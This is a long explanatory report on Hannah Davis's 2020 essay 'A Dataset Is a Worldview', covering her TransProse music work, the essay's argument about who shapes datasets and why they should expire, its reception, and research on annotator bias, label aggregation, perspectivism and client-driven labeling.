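# Hannah Davis's essay "A Dataset Is a Worldview" (2020) and its reception

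## Hannah Davis and the argument of the essay

"A Dataset Is a Worldview" is a March 2020 essay by Hannah Davis, a researcher and generative musician (a composer who writes programs that produce the music) based in New York City. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as images or words, that developers use to train or test a machine-learning model. Davis argues that every dataset carries the outlook of the people who gathered it, labeled it and drew up its categories, and proposes that datasets should have expiration dates. This account of the essay relies on passages that other publications quoted or described.

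### Labels and ground truth

The argument is easiest to follow for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with answers. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lines of film dialogue into "joy" and "anger". The developer collects 1,000 lines and pays annotators (Davis writes "labelers") to pick one of the two words for each line. The word they pick is the label, and the set of possible labels, here "joy" and "anger", is the taxonomy.

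Training might use 900 of the lines. The model takes a line as input and outputs a probability for each category. Suppose the line is "Oh, wonderful, you're back", the annotator chose "joy", and the model at first gives joy a probability of 0.3. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the annotator's label, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce that error, then moves to the next line. After many rounds the model may give joy 0.9, and the error falls to about 0.1. The developer then runs the model on the 100 lines held back. If 85 of its answers match the labels, its accuracy is 85 percent.

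No one in this procedure goes back to the film. If the character was being sarcastic, "joy" is a mistake, but training still pushes the model toward it, and a model that answered "anger" would lose a point on the test. Engineers call such labels "ground truth", meaning that they treat them as correct when training or scoring a model. The term describes how the labels are used, but it is easy to take it as a description of their quality too.

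### TransProse

Davis came to datasets through music. In Data Stories' *Turning Data into Sound with Hannah Davis*, a 2019 podcast interview, Davis recalled a graduate class that spent one week on sonification, the representation of data as sound. Davis first gave every syllable of a prose passage a note, with higher notes for adjectives and adverbs, but many of the results sounded alike. Davis then asked why people read novels, decided that they read for the emotions, and tried to express those emotions in piano music. The result was TransProse, which began as a master's thesis at New York University, according to Live Science's *'TransProse' Software Creates Musical Soundtracks from Books*.

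The program needs some way to tell which words are emotional, so Davis used an emotion lexicon, a list of words each marked with the emotions that annotators associate with it. The computer scientists Saif Mohammad and Peter Turney compiled the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which covers about 14,000 English words. Annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, tagged the words for eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and two sentiments, positive and negative. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective Use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, explained that the annotators' task was to report how speakers of the language perceive a word, rather than to give "correct" answers, for which one might hire trained experts.

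*Generating Music from Literature* (Davis and Mohammad, 2014) describes how TransProse turns a novel into music. The program divides the novel into four sections and each section into four parts. For each of the sixteen parts, it computes the share of words that carry any of the eight emotions and the share that carry each one separately. These shares, called emotion densities, determine nearly everything in the music.

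The key depends on the whole book. If positive words outnumber negative ones, the piece is in C major, and otherwise in C minor. Three melodies then play at once. One follows the density of all emotion words together, and the other two follow the book's most common and second most common emotions. To place the first melody on the keyboard, the program subtracts the sadness density from the joy density. Calling the difference *J*, the rule is:

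octave = 4 + round( 2 × (*J* − *J*min) / (*J*max − *J*min) )

*J*min and *J*max are the lowest and highest values in a collection of novels, so the saddest book gets octave 4 and the happiest gets octave 6. A melody that follows joy or trust is one octave above the first melody, one that follows anger, disgust, fear or sadness is one octave below it, and one that follows surprise or anticipation is in the same octave.

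Tempo ranges from 40 to 180 beats a minute. It rises with the density of anger and joy, which Davis and Mohammad counted as active emotions, and falls with the density of sadness, which they counted as passive. The other five emotions do not affect it.

Each of the sixteen parts becomes one bar, which ranges from a single long note for a calm part to sixteen short notes for a highly charged one, with three steps between. The program then divides the part into one piece per note, and the density of each piece determines the note's pitch. In C major, the pitches from lowest to highest density are C, G, E, A, D, F, B. They sound roughly less settled against the base note C as density rises, so a more emotional passage has more notes and is more dissonant.

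The music for Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, a novel whose leading emotions are sadness and fear, is in C minor at 42 beats a minute, with the main melody in octave 4 and the other two an octave lower. The music for *Peter Pan*, whose leading emotions are trust and joy, is in C major at 180 beats a minute and two octaves higher.

Much of this is a matter of taste. Davis and Mohammad settled on three melodies because two sounded thin and four less cohesive, and they described their tempo limits as subjective. They also wrote that there is "no one right way" to capture the emotions of a text in music. Their evidence that the pieces fit the books was their own listening, and they left tests with other listeners to future work. The paper cites a songwriting handbook for the order of the pitches, but in the interview Davis called it a ranking by what "I personally thought" was consonant, which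 she made after struggling to find an objective mapping.

The same settings worked for all the novels whose music the podcast played, but Davis had to change the mapping for news articles and for the 2016 presidential debates. Davis told Data Stories of having been curious to find "this underlying true model, which I have since discarded." The remark was about turning text into music and did not mention labels, but it shows that Davis had looked for the single right translation of feeling into data, over several years and several kinds of text, and had stopped expecting to find it.

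### The Laughing Room

In a later project, Davis chose the training data with a particular outlook in mind. *The Laughing Room* was an installation by the writer and artist Jonny Sun, built to look like a television sitcom set and shown at the public library in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November 2018. Visitors sat and talked, and a laugh track played whenever an algorithm made by Davis rated something they said as funny. According to MIT News' *Inside "The Laughing Room"*, Davis collected stand-up comedy routines from YouTube and selected performances by women and people of color, to avoid building misogyny and racism into how the program identified jokes. The model separated setups from punchlines, and the more probable a punchline was, the more intense the laughter. "Almost all machine learning starts from a dataset," Davis told an audience during the exhibition.

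On the podcast, Davis described the aim more modestly, as reducing the sexism and racism the algorithm would have. Neither account mentions a comparison with a model trained on other comedians, so the project is evidence of how Davis thought about data, but not of how well the remedy worked. Arts at MIT's *The Laughing Room* adds that the algorithm picked up the vocal patterns that come before laughter. If so, the audiences in the recordings were in effect annotators who unknowingly labeled the funny parts by laughing.

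### From talk to essay

NYU Tisch's *Hannah Davis*, a biography from spring 2018, mentions an interest in "subjective data" that grew out of work on emotions in AI. Another biography from that year, on the page for Davis's talk *Generating Music From Emotion (and other experiments)*, also mentions an interest in bias. The essay apparently describes a more specific experience that led to its argument. According to the data-visualization site FlowingData, Davis had been working with a model for some time before realizing that its underlying data was flawed, and this led to the view that "a dataset is a worldview". Neither FlowingData nor the biographies identify the dataset, though the biographies make something from the emotion work a natural guess.

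Davis first presented the argument in a talk at the Library of Congress in September 2019, almost certainly at the Machine Learning + Libraries Summit on September 20, a one-day meeting of 75 people from libraries, museums and universities. The Library of Congress's *Machine Learning + Libraries Summit* describes a program of "lightning talks" and group exercises in which ethics and transparency were recurring subjects. WS-DL's *Attending the Machine Learning + Libraries Summit at the Library of Congress* (2019), a participant's post on a research group's blog, lists Davis as a speaker in the session on future possibilities and challenges, but the only detail it gives about her talk is the name of a tagging tool.

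The essay was online by 12 March 2020, when a member of the community site MetaFilter linked to it. The post, *On subjective data, why datasets should expire, & data sabotage* (2020), calls the essay a slightly expanded version of the Library of Congress talk. The post takes its title from the essay's subtitle and gives no detail about the data sabotage mentioned there.

Davis fell ill with COVID-19 later the same month and went on to co-found the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, a group of patients who study Long Covid. In *Testimony before the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis*, Davis (2022) told members of Congress about two years of severe cognitive dysfunction and memory loss. The older subject remained part of Davis's work, and the Collaborative lists "modeling worldviews" and tools for countering bias in datasets among Davis's areas.

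### The argument

In the passage that FlowingData reproduces, Davis first names the people who "scrape and collect the data", whether researchers, artists or companies. They decide what goes into the dataset. Because this group includes artists, the claim applies to Davis's own selection of comedians as much as to a company's image collection.

Davis next considers the annotators, who she writes may have labeled the data by hand, "unknowingly", or through a service such as Mechanical Turk, "which comes with its own demographic biases". The workers on such a site are not representative of humanity, which matters when a label records their judgement.

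The last group is the people who design the taxonomy, and their influence is the hardest to see in the finished product. The emotion lexicon illustrates this well, though the example is this report's and not Davis's. Its eight categories are the six basic emotions of the psychologist Paul Ekman, plus trust and anticipation. An annotator who finds the word "homecoming" nostalgic cannot record that and must answer joy, sadness, both or neither. More annotators, or more careful ones, would not help, because the designers had excluded the answer before any of them began. Davis goes further and says that taxonomy makers are in many cases corporations whose motives are "directly incompatible with a high quality of life". That claim about business needs its own evidence, and a reader can reject it while accepting the rest of the passage.

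Davis then objects to how datasets are treated once they exist. TechCentral.ie's *Checking AI bias is a job for the humans* (22 April 2020) quotes her as saying that algorithms and creators alike treat them as "ground truth". An algorithm of the sort described above has to treat the labels this way, since the error it reduces is defined as distance from the label. Its creators, however, can remember that the labels came from particular people on a particular day, and Davis's complaint is that they tend not to.

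Davis writes that datasets are hard, slow and expensive to produce, so people use a finished one for a long time, and the judgements in it are still used after society has changed. Davis therefore makes the proposal for which the essay became known: "Our datasets can and should have expiration dates." Davis argues that people today have no reason to be bound by the values of the past and should not bind a future society to present conditions.

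Davis also warns that people who gather and label data, a task that looks simple, can easily "accidentally cause harm". People can cause this harm without hostile intent, just by carrying out the routine described at the start of this section as if it were clerical work.

Two claims run together here, and they need different kinds of support. The descriptive one is that people's choices shape data. In its weakest form nobody could deny it, since a dataset that nobody selected and nobody categorized does not exist. It becomes interesting when the choices make a large difference, and that varies from one dataset to another. Give the 1,000 lines of dialogue to a second group of annotators. If the two groups agree on 990 of them, it hardly matters which group the developer hired. If they agree on 600, the labels say a great deal about who was asked. (Even near-perfect agreement would not vindicate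 the taxonomy, because both groups had to choose from the same two words.)

The essay's normative claim, that the makers of a dataset should answer for their choices, does not follow from its descriptive claim that a dataset expresses a worldview. A maker can agree that the labels express a point of view and reply that this was the purpose. Mohammad defends the emotion lexicon in a similar way, saying that the annotators were there to report perceptions and that the list contains those perceptions. Whether makers are responsible for what their labels do also depends on what the dataset is for, whom a model trained on it could hurt, and whether they could have foreseen the use. A list of emotional words can do little damage when it sets the tempo of a piano piece. The same list could do more in a program that screens job applicants' letters, and the people who compiled it may never learn that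 it is used there.

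## How the essay was received

The first public responses to the essay came from a blogger, a few forum readers and a technology journalist. FlowingData posted an excerpt on 9 March 2020. The excerpt covers the collectors, annotators and taxonomy makers but ends before the proposal about expiration dates. Anyone who read only the excerpt would have thought Davis's argument was about who makes data and missed her point about how long people should keep using it.

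Three days later, a short discussion on MetaFilter dealt partly with the age of datasets. One commenter called "Datasets Should Expire" a convenient shorthand for the problems of using small, old datasets to analyze large, current ones. The commenter's example was the Brown Corpus, a collection of just over a million words of text published in the United States in 1961. For many years it was the standard basis for research on English, mainly because it was fairly easy to get in electronic form. Published writers of the time were overwhelmingly white, and some of their language is no longer acceptable. The commenter wrote that the people who annotated the corpus by hand were diligent but had the unconscious biases of their period.

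The example suits Davis's argument because it doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong. It also suggests a difficulty with expiration dates. If researchers relied on the Brown Corpus because they had little else, they would have lost it when it expired and had nothing better to use. Its age is also not a defect for someone studying the American English of 1961.

Another commenter wrote only that a dataset "Also needs a history of modifications." Such a history would matter if, for example, someone tidied the 1,000 lines of film dialogue by deleting 40 apparent duplicates and filling in missing labels with the most common answer. Without it, the next user would see a clean table and could not tell which labels came from an annotator. *Forgetting practices in the data sciences* (2022), a paper on how data workers lose track of their own decisions, suggests that this is common. Published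 accounts of data cleaning may mention replacing an odd entry with "a reasonable value" without explaining who decided what was reasonable. The paper also cites an analysis of a million Jupyter notebooks by Rule and colleagues, which found that relatively few programmers had written explanations next to their code, although the notebook format makes this easy.

People who clean data therefore belong with the three groups Davis names, because they also decide what a model learns from. A record of their changes would let a later user find and reverse a bad decision, which an expiration date cannot do.

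A third commenter agreed that "classification is violence", apparently a phrase from the essay, and described a feedback loop, giving the example of broadcasters who reinforce demographic stereotypes by planning programs around demographic data.

### Human correction as a remedy

The longest response was an IDG News Service article published on TechCentral.ie on 22 April 2020. It includes one of Davis's examples of an aging dataset: a search for "cell phone" in ImageNet, a large image collection created in 2009, returns flip phones. The article's writer endorsed expiration dates as a way to make models keep up with society, then added a second remedy, credited to research by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which people correct the data before training or the model's results afterwards. The writer acknowledged in a parenthesis that these people would have biases too.

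That concession needs more discussion than a parenthesis allows. If datasets carry worldviews because people make them, a person who corrects a dataset adds another worldview to it. A corrector who has seen the film can change the label on the sarcastic "Oh, wonderful, you're back" from "joy" to "anger", which improves the dataset because the corrector knows something the annotator did not. But if half the audience hears affection in a scene and the other half hears irritation, the corrector can only take a side. Neither correction changes the taxonomy.

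Checking a model's results can reveal patterns that an annotator working line by line would probably miss. Someone who looks through 1,000 predictions might notice that the model labels women's lines as angry twice as often as men's. So human correction can help when the correctors have better information than the annotators had. Davis's point still applies, though, and anyone who uses human correction should ask the same questions about the correctors as about the annotators.

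### Few citations

Few works appear to cite the essay. No scholarly paper, library report or course reading list that cites it has been found, though some may exist.

The essay is missing from some places where one might expect it. The Library of Congress, where Davis gave the original talk, later released a report on machine learning in libraries by Ryan Cordell, an English professor at Northeastern University. The blog post announcing the report, *Machine Learning + Libraries*, mentions the September 2019 summit but not Davis. In 2022, Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, compiled a reading list on the study of datasets. Davis's essay is not among the twelve entries in its "starting points" section. The list is mainly academic, but that section includes another essay published online, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's "Excavating AI" (2019).

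One likely reason for the lack of citations is that scholars already had sources for the idea. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna wrote in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) that "Viewing data as non-neutral is not a new concept" and could cite two decades of work, including Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's book on the politics of classification. An academic who wanted a reference for Davis's descriptive claim would probably have chosen one of these. The lack of citations is therefore weak evidence about how many people read the essay, but it does mean there is no good basis for crediting Davis with influencing later work on the same theme unless that work credits her.

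### A study of 113 datasets

The study by Scheuerman and colleagues, who were all at Google at the time, is the most systematic of these later works. Its review of earlier research does not mention Davis. The researchers wanted to know what the creators of image and video datasets for computer vision write about making them.

They began with 50,694 computer-vision papers and used the papers' keywords to list tasks, such as recognizing faces or detecting pedestrians. They then sampled papers for each task, noted the datasets involved and followed references to others, which gave them 487 datasets. From these they took the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and a further 100, divided in proportion among datasets of faces, bodies and other things. The 113 datasets had 114 publications because the researchers counted two ImageNet papers separately. For each one they recorded up to 95 variables,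 and they also collected the creators' statements about what makes data good.

| What the publications reported | Count |
|---|---|
| Human annotation | 63 of 114 |
| Any description of the annotators | 40 of those 63 |
| Annotators' demographics | 5 of those 63 |
| Whether annotators were paid | 4 of those 63 |
| Demographics of the people in the images | 41 of 100 datasets with human subjects |
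| Review by an ethics board | 5 of 100 datasets with human subjects |

One of the five publications that gave annotators' demographics described a set of photographs of children's facial expressions. Its creators reported that the annotators were 100 undergraduates at Rutgers University's Newark campus, half men and half women, with an average age of about 21. They also gave the students' ethnic backgrounds. A user who knows this can at least ask whether the students read a child's face as the child's parents would. The other 58 publications did not give the demographics a user would need to raise such questions.

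Scheuerman and colleagues concluded that dataset creators favor efficiency over care. One team, for example, advertised that its labels from Mechanical Turk had cost less than $250. They also concluded that creators favor universality over attention to a particular context, impartiality over "positionality" (an open acknowledgement of the social position from which someone sees the world), and work on models over work on data. Of the 114 publications, 97 also presented a new algorithm, and on average only 41 percent of a publication's paragraphs described the dataset.

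PASCAL, a well-known set of labeled photographs, is a good example of a dataset presented as impartial. Its creators called the images very "unbiased" because the people who took them had not been thinking of object-recognition research. That rules out one kind of bias, but people who take personal photographs also choose what is worth photographing, and Davis's argument applies to their choices too.

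These findings concern documentation, a narrower subject than worldviews. A team may have recruited its annotators carefully and left out the details for lack of space. The researchers also did not have a second group of annotators relabel any images, so the study cannot show how much the labels depended on who assigned them. It does show that readers usually cannot learn from a vision dataset's publication whose judgement the dataset contains. The sample runs from 1994 to 2020, with an average year of 2011, so the findings may not apply to newer datasets.

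The study's own data also came from particular people. The first author did most of the coding, and the team did not calculate a formal measure of agreement, arguing that the coding required interpretation. Instead, each member checked five datasets coded by each of the others, and they discussed their disagreements. They also described their backgrounds and acknowledged that computer-vision researchers might characterize their values differently. The coders' outlook has very little effect on a count such as 5 of 63, but a good deal more on the four pairs of values.

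### Guides and teaching materials

Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews*, an interactive explainer that Dylan Baker wrote in January 2022, has almost the same title as Davis's essay but does not mention Davis in its text or acknowledgments. Baker does thank Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, two of the computer-vision study's authors. That study, which came out a few months before the explainer, described a dataset as a "reflection of a particular worldview". Baker could have taken "worldview" from the study, from Davis or from ordinary English, so the similar title is not good evidence of influence.

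Besides an exercise in sorting shapes, Baker offers two sets of labels for a photograph of the Seattle skyline: "building" and "tree", and "structure, nonreligious" and "plant, non medicinal". Both sets are accurate, and the second looks strange only to people who do not usually divide the world that way. Baker therefore advises that a dataset that seems neutral may just match the reader's own outlook. Baker also suggests asking who paid for the data, which Davis's three groups of questions do not quite cover.

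The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna became research director, published *Every dataset has a perspective*, a short illustrated booklet on the same theme. It starts with a tree that a dataset could describe as a healthy adult spruce, a source of firewood and edible tips, an object 26 feet tall, or a premium Christmas tree worth $250 to $300. All these descriptions could be true, and any number of annotators might agree on the height, but the decision to record height and not, say, medicinal use reflects an outlook.

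The most practical of these works is *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* by Ciston (2025), which Knowing Machines first published in 2023. None of its 94 numbered references is to Davis. Ciston lists questions for each stage of a dataset's life, including where it came from and who will eventually retire it. Some of them lead to definite decisions. For example, if the people in a dataset did not consent to uses like the one planned, Ciston advises developers to find another dataset, and if consent was impossible to obtain, Ciston calls "just don't build it" a responsible choice. Ciston also tells people who alter a dataset to document the changes and provide the original alongside the new version, much as the MetaFilter commenter had asked. The guide does not test whether teams that use these questions do less harm.

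One of its cases shows why the later uses of a dataset matter. Since 2017 the German Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used accent-recognition software to help judge where asylum seekers come from. The office does not disclose the training data, but the sound artist Pedro Oliveira found that it probably came from two 1990s collections of unscripted Arabic telephone calls at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2019 the software had an error rate of 20 percent, and officials had used it 9,883 times.

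Ciston also draws on research that complicates Davis's account of the annotators. In a multi-year analysis of outsourced data work, Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada found that most of the classification choices given to workers were either-or, and that clients encouraged the workers to ignore ambiguity. The categories reflected the worldviews of the clients, who considered them self-evident. Davis lists the annotators' worldview alongside those of the collectors and the taxonomy makers, as if each group had its own influence on the dataset. Under instructions like these, the annotators' own views may have very little effect on the labels.

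## Whose judgement the labels record

Annotators' own views sometimes have little effect on labels, and people disagree about whose views the labels contain. Davis's answer includes the annotators. Perspectivism, the view that developers should keep and model annotators' disagreements instead of reducing them to one answer, supports hers. Many engineers regard most disagreement as error that clearer instructions and better checks would remove. Some researchers who study data workers reply that labels mainly follow the instructions of whoever pays for them. The emotion lexicon behind TransProse is a useful first case because researchers have examined both its mistakes and its makers' attempts to prevent them.

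### Errors in the emotion lexicon

In *Hell Hath No Fury?*, Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021) found "lesbian" and "fat" marked with disgust and sadness, and "mosque" with anger. Other entries are merely odd, such as "stone" with anger. The paper also mentions "woman" marked with anger, but only in a comparison, where it is "as if" the annotators had been reading the line about hell having no fury like a woman scorned. Its lists of faulty entries do not include the word.

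Many of the lexicon's faulty labels don't reflect anyone's outlook. The lexicon does not distinguish parts of speech, so "console" is labelled with sadness, which suits the verb but not the piece of furniture. Zad and colleagues estimated that this problem affects about a third of the words labelled with emotions. They also estimated that roughly 600 more entries reflect meanings that hold only in certain contexts, and that at least a few hundred reflect simple errors or biases.

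Their explanation is partly speculative too. The questionnaire asked only how much a word is associated with each emotion, which may have led annotators to look for a connection and find one. Annotators also saw each word without a sentence around it. The explanation accounts fairly well for "tree", which is labelled with six of the eight emotions, but less well for "mosque", which is labelled only with anger. Annotators looking for connections could also have found joy and trust, since the questionnaire asked about those in the same way. A stereotype shared by several annotators seems a likelier cause.

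To correct the lexicon, the team set aside the 9,719 words with no emotion and looked up the other 4,463 in WordNet, a dictionary database. Splitting them by part of speech gave 6,166 entries. A program then checked whether a second, smaller emotion lexicon supported each entry, either directly or through a synonym or the words of its definition. It found support for 2,328. Two of the researchers reviewed all 6,166 by hand, consulting definitions and examples of usage. After this review, 3,686 entries kept at least one emotion and 2,480 became neutral.

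The two correctors had a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.928, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also ran an existing program that detects emotions in fairy tales with both the original and the corrected lexicon. The corrections raised its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, from 0.435 to 0.484.

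This supports the engineers' view. Two people who had practised a clear procedure over several pilot rounds nearly always reached the same answer, and the result worked better. Their agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that every decision was correct. For example, they labelled the noun "desert" neutral, but someone who has been lost in one might consider it negative.

### What quality control can catch

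Mohammad and Turney took precautions when they built the lexicon. *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013) describes asking five people about each word, at four cents a time. Before the questions about emotion, each annotator had to pick the word closest in meaning to the target. For "startle" the choices were "automobile", "shake", "honesty" and "entertain", so someone clicking at random would be wrong three times in four.

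When an annotator got this question wrong, the makers threw out that person's other answers about the word. They discarded all the answers of anyone who got fewer than two-thirds of these questions right. They then calculated how often each remaining annotator agreed with the majority about emotions, and dropped 111 people whose rate of agreement was more than two standard deviations from the average. That left 38,726 completed questionnaires, from about 2,216 people, covering 8,883 word senses.

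Mohammad's slides, *The Search for Emotions, Creativity, and Fairness in Language*, describe a stricter check for a later lexicon, which rates words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. Mohammad answered about 2 percent of the questions in advance and mixed them in with the rest. Annotators who got less than 80 percent of these right could not continue, and Mohammad discarded all their answers.

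Such checks are good at finding people who are bored, cheating or unfamiliar with a word, but they miss a prejudice that most annotators share. A person who associates mosques with anger can still know what a mosque is, and will pass the vocabulary question. Comparing annotators with the majority helps even less, because a person who regularly rejects a common stereotype looks unusual. Questions with preset answers could expose a shared prejudice, but only if the person setting them doesn't share it and happens to include the right words.

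The wording of the questions also affected how often annotators agreed. In a pilot with about 2,100 terms, Mohammad and Turney asked one set of annotators which emotions a word "evokes" and another set which emotions it is "associated" with. All five annotators agreed 55.8 percent of the time with the first wording and 61.0 percent with the second. For surprise, agreement rose from 54.0 to 67.3 percent, while for fear it fell slightly.

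The makers suspected that "evokes" had led people to draw on their varied personal experience, and that "associated" led them to report what is widely accepted. If so, the second wording produced more agreement by asking a different question, though an engineer could take the increase as a sign that a better instruction had removed error. Someone whose grandmother's funeral was full of lilies may correctly answer "sadness" to the first question and "joy" to the second.

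Even with the better wording, kappa averaged only 0.29 across the eight emotions. All five annotators agreed much more often than readers might expect from that figure, because most words have no particular emotion and annotators often agree by chance. Mohammad later advised users to expect some clearly wrong entries and warned against treating the majority's answer as the standard one. In Mohammad's account, the lexicon "simply captures the perceptions of the majority group among the annotators". Mohammad has released the individual answers where possible.

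Researchers who read the entry for "mosque" that way can use it as evidence of prejudice. For other uses, Mohammad recommends removing unsuitable entries first.

### How a majority vote hides a minority

Most datasets give a model one label for each example, so someone has to reduce the annotators' answers to one. This step is called aggregation, and the usual method is a majority vote. The final label can differ from an annotator's answer even when no one has made a mistake.

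Suppose ten annotators, seven from group A and three from group B, vote on whether a post is offensive. One person from A and all three from B say it is, so the post gets the label "not offensive" by 6 votes to 4. If the developer had instead hired three people from A, none of whom found the post offensive, and seven from B, all of whom did, the same post would have been labelled "offensive" by 7 votes to 3.

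Hiring more people does not solve this. If 1,000 annotators divide between the groups as the first ten did, and object at the same rates, there will be 400 objections and the label will still be "not offensive". What matters is the mix. Let *b* be the share of annotators from group B, where everyone objects, while one in seven objects in group A. The expected share of objections is

*b* + (1 − *b*)/7

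which passes one half when *b* is 5/12, or about 42 percent. Below that the label follows most of A, and above it the label follows B. Nothing in the finished dataset would tell a user how close the vote was or which side of that line the developer had landed on.

Creangă and Dinu (2024) make the perspectivist case against this in *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews*. They distinguish a weak form of perspectivism, in which developers collect several answers but aggregate them or delete the examples people disagree about, from a strong form that keeps the answers for training. A developer could train a model on the split in answers, such as 40 percent offensive and 60 percent not, or train a separate model for each annotator.

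Creangă and Dinu argue that the percentages are not enough, because they give a model no information about which people hold which view. Their example is whether "It is dark outside" implies that it is dangerous to go out. The answer depends on who is going out and where. They want datasets to include annotators' backgrounds, values and reasons. They do not think every answer is equally good. They propose that annotators explain their labels and then review them, which should catch some careless mistakes without removing real disagreements.

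Their own test used only 290 social-media posts, all judged by the same two people, a liberal white man and a moderately conservative white woman. A model trained on aggregated labels had an F1 score of 0.30, separate models for the two annotators reached 0.36, and adding the annotators' backgrounds raised this to 0.38. Perspectivists would predict the first gain. The second is hard to interpret because each model learned from only one person, whose background was the same for every post, so the model could not learn from it how groups differ.

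### How much demographics explain

The example with groups A and B assumes that people's answers depend heavily on their group, and Davis's remark about the "demographic biases" of Mechanical Turk seems to assume something similar. The evidence for such a dependence is mixed, and on the whole weaker than one might expect.

Creangă and Dinu summarize an early study by Sap and colleagues (2022) as finding that annotators with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to label African American English as toxic and less likely to see anti-Black language as harmful. The finding concerns annotators' beliefs, which can differ greatly among people of the same race, age and sex.

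A year later Orlikowski and colleagues tested group membership directly. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), they grouped annotators by one attribute at a time, such as age, and gave the model a separate layer for each group. The model did no better than one without this information or one with annotators assigned to random groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for large language models. Training them on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions of how individuals would rate a text, but training them on those individuals' earlier ratings improved the predictions by a relatively large margin.

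Studies that directly measure differences between groups tend to find some, usually small. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labeled social-media posts about US elections. The researchers measured associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The association between annotators' ideology and the label "conspiracy" was 0.06, and the one for party affiliation was similarly weak. The largest figure was 0.27, for ideology and the label "speculation". *P1SCO* (2026), a perspectivist dataset, shows a statistically significant difference in which labels men and women chose (χ² = 143.33 with 10 degrees of freedom). With enough labels, even a small difference produces a large χ², so the figure is better evidence that a difference exists than that it is large.

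Annotators' demographics can have a large effect on labels in some cases but little effect overall. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism in tweets, attributed 92 percent of the variation in labels to differences between the tweets and the other 8 percent to annotators' demographics and unexplained error. Gender and age had no significant effect. However, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators, and 0.46 times as high for Latino annotators as for white annotators.

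Both can be true because the same odds ratio changes the percentages much more for a borderline tweet than for a blatant one. If 20 percent of white annotators would call a tweet sexist (odds of 1 to 4), the ratios imply that about 58 percent of Black annotators and 10 percent of Latino annotators would. A majority vote on that tweet could easily go either way depending on who was hired. If 99 percent of white annotators would call a tweet sexist, the ratio for Black annotators implies 99.8 percent, and the choice of annotators hardly matters. Most of the tweets may have been closer to this blatant kind.

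Newer evidence on the other side comes from *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, which reports that combinations of attributes, unlike single ones, help substantially to explain how people label. This is plausible, since being young may mean something different for a rural man and an urban woman. But detailed combinations can come close to identifying individuals. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 200 combinations, so in a pool of 300 annotators many people would be the only one with their combination. Testing a model on annotators who were not in its training data would help to show whether it had learned about groups or about particular people.

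For now, the individual seems to matter more than the group. This fits Davis's claim about annotators' worldviews better than the remark about demographics, because a worldview need not depend on age or sex. It also makes the practical problem harder, because a developer can fairly easily balance a team by gender and age and still miss the people who would have disagreed. However, a person's past labels can predict the next one without reflecting a worldview, since someone who calls nearly everything offensive is very predictable, whether they do so out of conviction or impatience.

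### What the client wants

In industry, developers often try to keep these differences out of the data. *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarized a study in which Kapania, Taylor and Wang surveyed 44 machine-learning practitioners and interviewed 16. Most accepted that annotators' backgrounds affect the data, but few considered those backgrounds when recruiting. They tended to blame disagreement on faulty guidelines, ambiguous tasks or annotators' lack of knowledge or motivation, and regarded objectivity as a skill people could learn. Many hired through outside companies and knew little about who did the work.

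Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied this arrangement by spending several weeks at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducting 24 interviews, including some with managers and engineers elsewhere. Their paper quotes Davis's essay at length and comments that Davis "wonderfully puts it". At least one scholarly paper therefore cited the essay within months of its publication, which corrects the earlier account of its citations.

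Annotators on one project in Sofia labeled faces in photographs by sex, age and ethnicity, using categories the client had sent by email. The researchers could not see how anyone would decide from a photograph whether a person was over 65, but Ali, who managed the project, found it easy and said that none of the annotators had asked him a question. If they had been unsure, they would have gone to the client. "We usually obey everything that they say," the company's founder said.

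In Buenos Aires, a reviewer named Elisabeth recalled being certain about an interpretation until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she had been wrong all along. On another project there, a potential client let the team decide how to classify vehicles at a gas station, but the quality analyst still described the job as guessing "what the client would value the most". Any worldview those labels express is partly the one the annotators attributed to the client.

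In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) extended such observations into a broader criticism of research on annotator bias. They argue that this research often assumes workers have enough freedom to label according to their personal opinions, when many do not. One Venezuelan annotator they interviewed had a monthly pension worth one US dollar, and people on labeling platforms risk a ban if they ignore instructions. Workers in that position have good reason not to dispute a category. Clients may also clean and relabel the data after delivery. Miceli, Posada and Yang still call datasets "a worldview", so they are disputing the idea that the worldview belongs mainly to the workers.

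The case is convincing for the companies Miceli, Schuessler and Yang visited, but they chose firms with traditional management partly because the hierarchy would be easier to see there than on a platform. They also did not compare labels made under different instructions. When annotators called the labels self-evident, the researchers took it as a sign that the annotators had come to accept the client's categories as natural. That may be right, but for some images the annotators may simply have agreed with the client.

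The pilot for the emotion lexicon comes closer to a direct test and partly supports them. Changing one word in the question raised five-way agreement about surprise by 13 percentage points, but plenty of disagreement remained under both wordings. Instructions seem to matter most where a client checks the work and can reject it, as in the face project. On Mechanical Turk, with a subjective question and no correct answer to enforce, individual annotators have more room to use their own judgement.

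Some projects try to give contributors that room. In *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), Hall, Dalal and colleagues describe World Wide Dishes, a collection of images and text about food. Community members supplied the data and helped decide how the research should work. Volunteers known as community ambassadors built trust and made it easier for people to take part. Involving the community in this way changes who gives the instructions, although the ambassadors and organizers still influence what the collection includes.

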